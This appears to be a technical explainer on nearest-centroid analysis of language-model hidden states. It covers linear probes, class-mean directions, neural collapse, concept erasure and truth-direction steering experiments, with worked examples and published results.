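# Nearest-centroid analysis of language model hidden states and what it shows about internal organisation

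## Hidden states and the four claims made about their geometry

Nearest-centroid analysis is a method for studying the internal workings of a language model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A researcher collects the hidden states for several groups of texts, averages each group, and checks whether the hidden states of new texts are closest to the average of their own group. If they are, and the groups also form separate clusters on a plot, researchers commonly conclude that the model organises meaning along some axis, such as abstract against concrete or true against false. This conclusion may be right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence, and a plot of separated groups supports at most the weakest of them.

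### From text to hidden states

Almost all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture for building them (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that might come next.

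Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. In the left-to-right models behind most chatbots, information can only come from the same or earlier positions. The other part, a small neural network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, as in the simplified formula that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives:

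r(ℓ+1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Here r(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that it has no privileged coordinates, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single number in a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself, which is one reason researchers look at distances, angles and directions instead.

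A hidden state is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A text of 20 tokens passing through 32 layers produces 640 hidden states, so researchers have to choose which to use. They often use the last token's because, as *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers generally believe that it integrates information from all the tokens before it. Others average over every position.

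The choice between using the last token's state and averaging over positions affects the result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fed the names of places and historical figures to Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and found that 97% of the names took up more than one token, with a median of three. At the input layer, the state at the last token of such a name is just the vector for its final fragment. That state can reflect the whole name only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens. An average over positions includes every fragment from the start, but a word that happens to recur in one group of texts can also pull that group's average towards it.

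A centroid is the average of a group's hidden states, and the class-mean direction is the vector from one group's centroid to another's. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to predict a label, such as "animal" or "tool".

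### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, underlies the use of these tools. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the step from "queen" to "king" in word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". But GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests and fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied one. The hypothesis took its current form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neural networks represent features of their input as directions.

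*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises this as a large dictionary with one direction per concept, where each hidden state is a weighted sum of a few of those directions. In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026), the state for "Paris" might be the sum of the directions for France, capital cities and art, without the direction for baseball.

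The hypothesis has become very popular. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, has clear counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of inputs. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects: that a fixed step turns one concept into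 another, that a weighted sum can recover a concept, and that a state is a sum of concept directions.

The most recent evidence is fairly favourable to linearity, with exceptions. Mackey and colleagues split hidden states into a linear part, which straight directions can describe, and a remainder that reflects curved structure. They then tested how well they could identify what the model was working on from each part. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the linear part alone did as well as the full state or better on all six of their test suites. In OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, it did worse on arithmetic, where earlier work had already found curved structure. They acknowledge that the split is approximate, and they read the states with a linear map, which may well miss nonlinear content.

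The hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions offers centroid analysis less support than it may seem to, because there is a direction between any two groups whose averages differ. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the model represents the difference between the groups as a concept, even if the hypothesis is true of many other concepts.

### Four claims behind one plot

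Consider an invented example. A researcher writes 200 short sentences, half with an animal word ("The otter was near the gate") and half with a tool word ("The chisel was near the gate"). The researcher records the hidden state at layer 12 for the last token of each sentence and draws the states on a two-dimensional plot. The animals are on the left and the tools on the right, with hardly any overlap. At least four claims could follow:

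- The label is decodable: someone can read it from the hidden states of held-out sentences, meaning sentences that played no part in computing the centroids or training the probe.
- The space is organised by the label: animal against tool explains more of the layout than comparable labels do, and it still does so when the wording changes.
- The structure is learned: training put it there, and it goes beyond what the words of the input already supply.
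- The structure is used: the model's output depends on it.

Lee and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between how a representation forms and how it is used, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the same mistake as a statistical error, in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. In its example, a researcher shows that a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it.

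**Decodable but not organised.** A label can be easy to decode from hidden states even when it explains little of how they are arranged. Suppose that hidden states have 1,000 dimensions, that each group has a bell-shaped spread with variance 1 in every dimension, and that the two centroids lie 6 units apart. A rule that splits the groups halfway between the centroids, 3 standard deviations from each, makes about one mistake in 740. Yet the difference between the groups adds only 9 units of variance (3 squared) to the 1,000 within them, so the label explains under 1% of the total variance. In the animal example, sentence length or tense might explain ten times as much, and the plot might look tidy only because the researcher chose the class-mean direction as its horizontal axis.

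In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one only about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clean clusters for the easy property and almost no separation by the hard one.

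Organisation also has to persist when the wording or context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a couple of examples, the two kinds of answer swapped sides. To find a more robust direction, they then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. The new direction stayed roughly stable through long conversations for general science questions. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it still reversed. An animal–tool axis that held in plain statements might similarly fail in riddles or fairy tales, where tools can talk.

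Hidden states can be organised by category even if the model's layers did not learn that organisation. Suppose the distinction between animals and tools dominates the layout in every wording the researcher tries. Words such as "otter", "heron" and "badger" occur in similar company in ordinary text. A static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with, would group them without using the context of a particular sentence. If it reproduces the whole pattern, the researcher has no evidence that the model's layers added anything. A word like "crane" would make a better test. Its static vector is the same for the bird and the machine, so a model whose states put the two on different sides must have used the context.

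Published results partly support this concern. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, using only averaged static vectors for the words in each name. Language models do considerably better on the same names, so their states carry more information about location than these vectors. The relevant number is the gap between the two scores, and a study that reports only the language model's score leaves it out.

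Some structure does not require training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that classified 300 film-review sentences as positive or negative. It reached "nontrivial" accuracy on hidden states from a version of the language model BERT whose weights were entirely random. A random network still gives a word the same starting vector each time it occurs, so texts that share words get similar averages. In the experiment with binary digits, too, a probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Training increased the share of the layout that this property took up.

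Finally, a model may learn a structure without using it. Suppose training did produce the animal–tool structure, including for "crane". While the model is running, the researcher moves the last-token state of a sentence about an otter to the tool side, and the model still writes about the otter's fur exactly as before. This could happen if later layers get their information about the otter from the position of the word "otter" rather than from the copy at the end of the sentence.

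*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case where information is present but apparently unused. On trials where a language model had given the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B only partly matched what the model uses. They split the hidden states into 16,384 component features, then listed the 100 most closely aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The lists had 12 features in common. Removing 16 shared features changed the answer on 13% of statements, against 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The overlap is far above chance and the probe's direction as a whole does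 affect behaviour, so the probe is not meaningless, but a large weight in a probe is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

One of the four claims can hold even when the one before it does not. In the digit experiment, the network's correct answers depended on the hard property, so the network used it, even though it explained only about 5% of the variance and did not organise the space. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the states at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in states from a different image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the swaps did change the answer. A weak probe result at one layer therefore does not rule out that the model uses the states there.

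## How nearest-centroid assignment works

The nearest-centroid rule assigns a hidden state to the group whose average is closest to it. It needs only a few labelled examples per group and almost no tuning, so researchers often try it first. What it can show depends on how they measure distance and what they report besides accuracy.

### From labelled groups to a decision

Take the animal and tool sentences again. The researcher fixes one layer and one token position, here layer 12 and the last token, and sets some sentences aside as held-out data. The remaining sentences give one centroid per group:

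c_k = (sum of the hidden states in group k) / n_k

where n_k is the number of sentences in group k. For each held-out sentence, the researcher records the hidden state h at the same layer and position, measures its distance to every centroid, and assigns it to the nearest. Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences that end up in their own group.

Accuracy can be inflated when similar items appear on both sides of the split. If "The otter was near the gate" helps to build the animal centroid and "The otter was near the door" is held out, the rule may classify the second sentence correctly just because both contain "otter". Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, computed centroids for the answers to factual questions and avoided this problem by keeping all questions about the same person, place or film on one side of the split.

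Although distances involve squares, the rule is linear. Expanding the squared distance from h to a centroid gives:

|h − c_k|² = |h|² − 2 c_k·h + |c_k|²

Here c_k·h is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The term |h|² is the same for every group, so it cannot affect which distance is smallest. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest score:

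c_k·h − |c_k|²/2

With two groups, A and B, the rule assigns a state h to A when (c_A − c_B)·(h − m) is positive, where m is the midpoint between the centroids c_A and c_B. The boundary is a flat plane through m, perpendicular to the class-mean direction, so only a state's position along that direction affects its assignment. The rule is a linear classifier whose weights are computed directly from the two centroids. With more groups, flat boundaries divide the space into cells, one around each centroid.

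### Three ways to measure closeness

Some researchers use cosine similarity instead of plain distance, and others whiten the states first, so that a difference counts for less in a direction where states vary a lot. These choices can change which group a state is assigned to. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and, within each of three groups, a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The new state is at (6, 3).

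| Group | Centroid | Plain distance | Cosine similarity | Whitened distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 5) | **2.0** | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| B | (12, 6) | 6.7 | **1.00** | 3.4 |
| C | (2, 3) | 4.0 | 0.87 | **1.0** |

A is nearest by plain distance. B has the highest cosine similarity, because (6, 3) and (12, 6) point in the same direction from the origin and cosine ignores length. Whitening divides horizontal differences by 4, which makes C the nearest because its horizontal distance of 4 units is only one standard deviation, while A is two standard deviations away vertically.

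Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the average of the three centroids from every vector leaves all the Euclidean distances the same, but changes the nearest centroid by cosine from B to C. A paper that reports "nearest centroid by cosine" should therefore state whether its authors centred the states first.

### When the nearest centroid is the best guess

Assigning each state to the nearest centroid minimises the average number of errors under fairly strict conditions. Suppose that each group's states follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that is equally wide in all directions, with the same width σ for every group, and that all groups are equally common. The probability density of group k at h is then proportional to exp(−|h − c_k|²/2σ²), so the nearest centroid belongs to the most probable group. If some groups are more common than others, the best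 rule picks the group with the largest value of −|h − c_k|²/2 + σ² log p_k, where p_k is the group's share of the data. This moves the boundary towards the rarer group.

Real hidden states are rarely so round. If the groups share a stretched shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together), the relevant squared distance is:

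(h − c_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c_k)

This is the ordinary squared distance after whitening with Σ. Applying the nearest-centroid rule to the whitened states is called linear discriminant analysis, a method that dates back to R. A. Fisher in 1936. The boundary between two groups is still flat, but it is now perpendicular to Σ⁻¹(c_A − c_B) instead of c_A − c_B.

The two methods can give very different directions. For groups A and C in the example, the class-mean direction is 27° above the horizontal and the discriminant direction is 83° above it, so two researchers looking for "the axis" between the same groups could report directions 56° apart. If the groups also differ in shape, the best boundary is generally curved, and neither method can find it.

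Whitening requires the researcher to estimate Σ. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, far more than anyone can estimate reliably from a few hundred sentences. Rana therefore kept only the 128 directions in which the states varied most and rescaled each to the same variance. Without this rescaling, a few dimensions with very large values would have determined every distance. However, the method loses any difference between groups that lies outside those 128 directions.

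Rana also rescaled by the variation across all states, whereas discriminant analysis uses the variation within groups. With two groups, both methods give the same boundary in the directions kept, because the two measures of variation differ only along the line between the centroids. With more groups, the boundaries can differ.

### What accuracy leaves out

The rule always picks a group, even when none fits. If the groups are animals and tools, the hidden state for a sentence about the weather still falls on one side of the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a state at (500, 500) goes to B even though it is far from every group. Researchers can catch such cases by checking whether a state is unusually far from its nearest centroid compared with the members of that group.

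Nearest-centroid assignment can be accurate even when the groups overlap. Take two equally common, round Gaussian groups whose centroids are one standard deviation apart. The rule is right 69% of the time, although the groups' bell curves along the line through the centroids share 62% of their area. At two standard deviations, accuracy is 84% and the curves share 32%. Beating chance is even easier with many groups. In the layer just before answers became easy to read, Rana's centroids identified the model's answer for 28% to 35% of questions, compared with 6% to 8% when the answers were shuffled. In that layer, the spread of the questions was much larger than the distances between the centroids.

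Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, make the same distinction for recurrent networks, an older architecture. They used discriminant analysis to test whether flat boundaries could separate the hidden states by label. They tested for clusters separately, because low classification error does not imply that well-defined clusters exist.

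A useful complement to accuracy is the ratio of between-group to within-group scatter:

- Between-group scatter, B, is the average squared distance from each centroid to the centre of all centroids.
- Within-group scatter, W, is the average squared distance from each state to its own group's centroid.

A high B/W means the groups are tight compared with the distances between them. If the groups are the same size, B/(B + W) is the share of total variance that the label explains.

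This ratio can be very low even when accuracy is high. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the rule was almost always right, but B/W was only 9/1,000 because it also includes the spread in the 999 directions that do not affect accuracy.

Papers define this ratio differently. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use W/B, which is 111 in this example. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, also divide within-group by between-group scatter, but count only the within-group scatter in directions along which the centroids differ, and then divide by the number of groups. Their formula gives 0.056 on the same data. The same groups can therefore look very diffuse or tight depending on the formula, so a scatter ratio means little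 unless the formula is reported with it.

### Hidden Calibration: a practical success

In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025) used nearest-centroid assignment to improve few-shot classification, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new text. Normally, the model's answer is whichever label word, such as "positive" or "negative", gets the higher probability. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed output vector for that word. The choice between two words therefore depends on one direction, the difference between their output vectors. Positive and negative texts may not separate along that direction. When Cho and colleagues plotted restaurant reviews in OPT-2.7B, a small open model, the two groups overlapped heavily along it.

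Hidden Calibration ignores the label words' scores. For each label, it takes 16 prompts that end in a text with that label and averages their last-layer hidden states at the last token to get a centroid. It then gives each new prompt the label of the nearest centroid. The tests covered six models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters and ten datasets, with tasks including sentiment, emotion, news topics and hate speech. The scores below are macro F1 scores averaged over the ten datasets, with four solved examples in the prompt. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100, is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every label equal weight.

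| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2 (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label words | 30 | 29 | 38 |
| Label words, best recalibration | 42 | 35 | 44 |
| Centroids of output probabilities | 36 | 43 | 50 |
| Hidden Calibration | 47 | 54 | 60 |

The fairest comparison for Hidden Calibration is with centroids of the output probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because both methods learn from the same labelled examples. Hidden Calibration scores 10 to 12 points higher. Cho and colleagues conclude that probabilities are less informative than hidden states. That may be part of the reason, but the model computes its raw output scores from the hidden state with a linear map, and the vocabulary has many more words than the hidden state has dimensions, so very little information need be lost. Turning scores into probabilities also changes the distances between items, which could explain much of the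 gap.

The gains vary a lot by task. In Llama 2, the score for news topics rose from 10 with label words to 68 with Hidden Calibration. For film reviews, Hidden Calibration and the best recalibration method both scored 92. On a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, OPT-2.7B scored 48 with Hidden Calibration and 50 with label words. Plain distance and cosine similarity gave similar averages in both models that Cho and colleagues checked.

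These results are good evidence that many labels can be decoded from the last layer with few examples. They are much weaker evidence of a general internal axis, such as one from positive to negative, and Cho and colleagues' own transfer test is evidence against one. They took centroids from one dataset and used them on another with the same three labels (positive, neutral and negative). In OPT-2.7B, centroids from the same dataset improved on label words by 37 to 39 points for restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and financial news, and by 12 points for tweets. Swapping centroids between restaurant and laptop reviews still gave gains of 21 and 29 points, but for every other pair of datasets the change was between −4 and +10 points. If a single sentiment axis had produced the original gains, they should have carried over much better.

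The study also does not test whether the model's layers contributed the structure, because every method it compares uses the language model. A text-only baseline with the same 16 examples per label would help to test this. The news result is another case of a model containing information that its answer barely reflects. These points matter to researchers who want to describe the model's internal organisation, but need not concern practitioners who want a better classifier.

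### Neural collapse

Sometimes hidden states gather around their group's centroid because the network was trained to sort inputs into those groups. Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers on seven datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer, the states of each class moved closer to their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the output weights lined up with them. The networks' decisions also came to match the nearest-centroid rule. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

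The match with the nearest-centroid rule follows from the other properties. The rule picks the class with the largest c_k·h − |c_k|²/2. If all the centred means have the same length, the second term is the same for every class, so only c_k·h matters. An output layer whose weights are proportional to the means also picks the class with the largest c_k·h.

Hui and colleagues found that, even in image classifiers, collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. Centroid results from training data can therefore greatly overstate how tightly the same network clusters held-out data. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that disagreement with the nearest-centroid rule fell from about 0.9 to below 0.001 on training images, while a topological measure of the variation within classes rose. A class can thus become small relative to the distances between centroids and still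 have a complex internal shape.

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. But *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) explains that language breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. There are far more tokens than hidden-state dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops well before the error reaches zero. The same context can also have different continuations. In the children's stories used in the paper, over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma.

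Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and grouped their last-layer states by the token that came next. Larger and longer-trained models had less variation within groups, relative to the distances between groups, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest-centroid rule. However, the output weights did not line up with the group means, so the models moved only partway towards collapse. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement with the rule still correlated with better predictions on new text (R² = 0.49).

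In larger models, most of the variation remains within groups. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured states from the second-to-last layer of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, grouping the states by next token and the tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance, while differences between the categories made up only 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose centroids were nearly collinear. There was no consistent trend with model size.

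Abrahao also proves that collapse cannot be complete when context matters for the choice of token. Consider a category with two tokens, a and b. If the context affects which one comes next, the model needs different hidden states for different contexts, or it would give the same odds every time. The proof turns this into a minimum for the scatter W within the category:

W ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here q is the average probability of a, I is the information the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper bound on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The minimum is loose. When Abrahao measured the variance directly relevant to the choice for 286 token pairs, the median was 21 times its minimum. The result therefore explains why some scatter has to remain, but not why there is so much.

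The variation among the cosine similarities between pairs of centred class means is informative about collapse, but their average, a common measure, is not. In a perfectly collapsed network with K classes, every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), so researchers have taken an average near this value as evidence of collapse. But Abrahao shows that because centred means always add up to zero, their average cosine must be exactly −1/(K − 1) if they are equally long, even if the data are pure noise. With two classes, it is always −1. Abrahao withdraws his earlier claims that relied on this average.

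All these language-model results concern groups defined by the next token, which is what the models learned to predict. Nobody trained them to sort animals from tools, so neural collapse gives little reason to expect tight clusters for such labels, and wide scatter around their centroids is normal. Fine-tuning a model on the label itself could change this, but it does not guarantee collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked BERT-Base, an older language model, during fine-tuning on two text-classification datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. If a fine-tuned classifier does show tight groups, running the same analysis on the model before fine-tuning would show how much of that structure was already there.

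## Linear probes and class-mean directions

The nearest-centroid rule computes its weights directly from the group averages, while a linear probe learns its weights by fitting labelled examples. Both draw a flat boundary and often classify about equally well, but their directions can differ greatly. Which direction to report as "the axis" between two groups depends on what the axis is for.

### Training a logistic probe

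The most common linear probe is logistic regression. For the animal and tool sentences, it turns a hidden state h into a probability that the sentence is about an animal:

p(animal | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weight vector w has one number per dimension, and b is a single number that shifts the boundary. Training repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), so confident mistakes raise it the most. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w. Without this penalty, if a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, training can always lower the cross-entropy by making w longer, so w grows without limit.

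The probe scores both labels equally wherever w·h + b = 0. This boundary is perpendicular to w, so w is the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest. Researchers often report w as the model's axis for the label.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give an example of careful probe training in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied each hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly, and labelled the state by whether the resulting answer was correct. They kept all the states from a question on the same side of the train-test split, rescaled every dimension to the same spread, and chose the strength of the regularisation penalty without using the test questions.

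### Why the two directions differ

For two equally common Gaussian groups that share a covariance matrix Σ, the best probe weights follow the discriminant direction from the previous section, Σ⁻¹(c_A − c_B). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, the probe gives less weight to directions in which states vary for reasons unrelated to the label, and it can use one dimension to cancel noise in another.

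Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, with group A centred on (2, 0) and group B on (−2, 0). Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The groups have the same average height, so the class-mean direction is horizontal. Height is still useful, because a state that is higher than its group's average also tends to be further to the right. Subtracting 1.6 times the height from the horizontal coordinate removes this shared variation, which reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the centroids 4 units apart. The probe's direction is therefore (1, −1.6), which gives more weight to height than to the horizontal coordinate, even though average height is the same in both groups.

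| Direction | Angle from class-mean direction | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), class means | 0° | 2.3% |
| (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.28% |
| (1, −1.6), probe | 58° | 0.04% |
| (1, −3.2) | 73° | 2.3% |

Every direction between the first row and the last separates the groups at least as well as the class-mean direction does. Good separation therefore does not identify a single axis, even in two dimensions, and more dimensions allow more choice. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a proof that a direction, given a suitable scale and offset, can do better than a constant guess exactly when its dot product with the class-mean difference is positive. Half of all directions meet this condition, although most of them would be only slightly better than guessing.

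Probe weights also differ greatly from class-mean directions in real models. When Mehrafarin and Konstas multiplied their probes' weights by the covariance of the states, which should undo the factor Σ⁻¹, they recovered almost exactly the class-mean direction (median cosine similarity 0.99). The original weights had a median cosine similarity to the multiplied weights of only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The formula predicts this difference, so it is not a sign that training failed.

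### Reading and editing

The probe's direction is usually better for classifying new states that resemble the training data, and it can be less sensitive to confounds. Suppose animal and tool states differ by 4 units horizontally because of their meaning, and by 3 units vertically because the animal sentences happen to be longer. Within each group, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The class-mean direction then tilts 37° towards length, and the probe's direction only 5°. The probe's direction tilts less because length varies a lot within each group. If length hardly varied, the probe would weight it heavily.

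The class-mean direction is more robust than the probe when the noise changes. If the correlation in the example with correlated coordinates disappears in new texts, the class-mean direction's error rate stays at 2.3%, but the probe's rises from 0.04% to 5.9%, because the probe now subtracts something unrelated to the noise it was meant to cancel. The class-mean direction also tends to be more stable across training sets. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe weights and 0.99 for the class-mean difference.

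Class means do not always generalise best to new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared class means, discriminant analysis and logistic regression on several kinds of true and false statements. They chose logistic regression for their main experiments based on how well the probes transferred from one kind of statement to another.

Theory favours the class-mean direction for editing hidden states. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can predict the group labels better than a constant if and only if all the groups have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every state with its group's centroid cannot increase a linear predictor's average loss, and if the centroids are all the same, the predictor then gives the same output for every state.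 With two groups, removing the difference between the means is therefore necessary and sufficient to make the label unavailable to linear predictors.

Their method makes the smallest edit that achieves this. For two groups, with δ = c_A − c_B, m the average of all states and Σ now the covariance of all states, it simplifies to:

h′ = h − δ × [(Σ⁻¹δ)·(h − m)] / [(Σ⁻¹δ)·δ]

The formula moves each state along the class-mean direction, δ, by a distance computed using the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹δ.

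Making the group means equal does not remove all information about the label. *MANCE* (2026) points out that the groups may still differ in spread, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Even a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). Suppose that, along some line, all of group A is at 0, while 80% of group B is at −1 and 20% is at 4. Both means are 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 90% of states correctly if the groups are equally common. The theorem does not rule this out because it is about average convex loss, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

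EleutherAI has also published a proof about edits that add a fixed vector to every state. Suppose the model reads a concept through an unknown linear readout that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant does. Adding the class-mean difference then always moves the readout in the intended direction, whereas adding a vector in any other direction would move some such readout the opposite way. This is a good reason to prefer class means when nothing else is known, but the proof assumes a linear readout and guarantees the sign of the effect, not its size.

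### What The Geometry of Truth found

The proof was partly meant to explain the results of Marks and Tegmark, who compared the two kinds of direction in the Llama 2 models. They wrote simple true and false statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and recorded hidden states at the full stop. For each set of statements, they computed the class-mean direction and trained a logistic probe.

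They then tested whether the directions affected the model's output. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label. The researchers added a direction to the hidden states near the end of the third statement, or subtracted it, and measured how far the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements exactly like true ones, or the reverse. Each cell below gives two scores, the first for making false statements look true and the second for making true statements look false.

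| Source of the direction | Probe, 13B | Class means, 13B | Probe, 70B | Class means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
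| Likely or unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

On the four sets of true and false statements, class-mean directions had a larger effect than linear probe directions in 14 of 16 comparisons, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference in effect was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

Part of the difference may come from the length of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the class-mean direction, the shift is the full distance between the centroids. For a probe at an angle θ to that direction, the shift is cos θ times as long, or about half the length at 58°. The results are still evidence against the idea that the 13B model uses the direction of the probe's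 weights to distinguish true from false statements, because the shorter shift would then have been enough. But they do not show what a longer shift along those weights would have done.

The last row is harder to explain because its directions came from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no true or false statements. The class-mean direction still had a strong effect in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. If so, a direction can change a model's true-or-false answers without representing truth.

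### How far truth directions transfer

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes often transferred between topics in the larger models. Every type of probe trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Later results on this transfer were mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions from seven datasets were largely perpendicular, and that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU.

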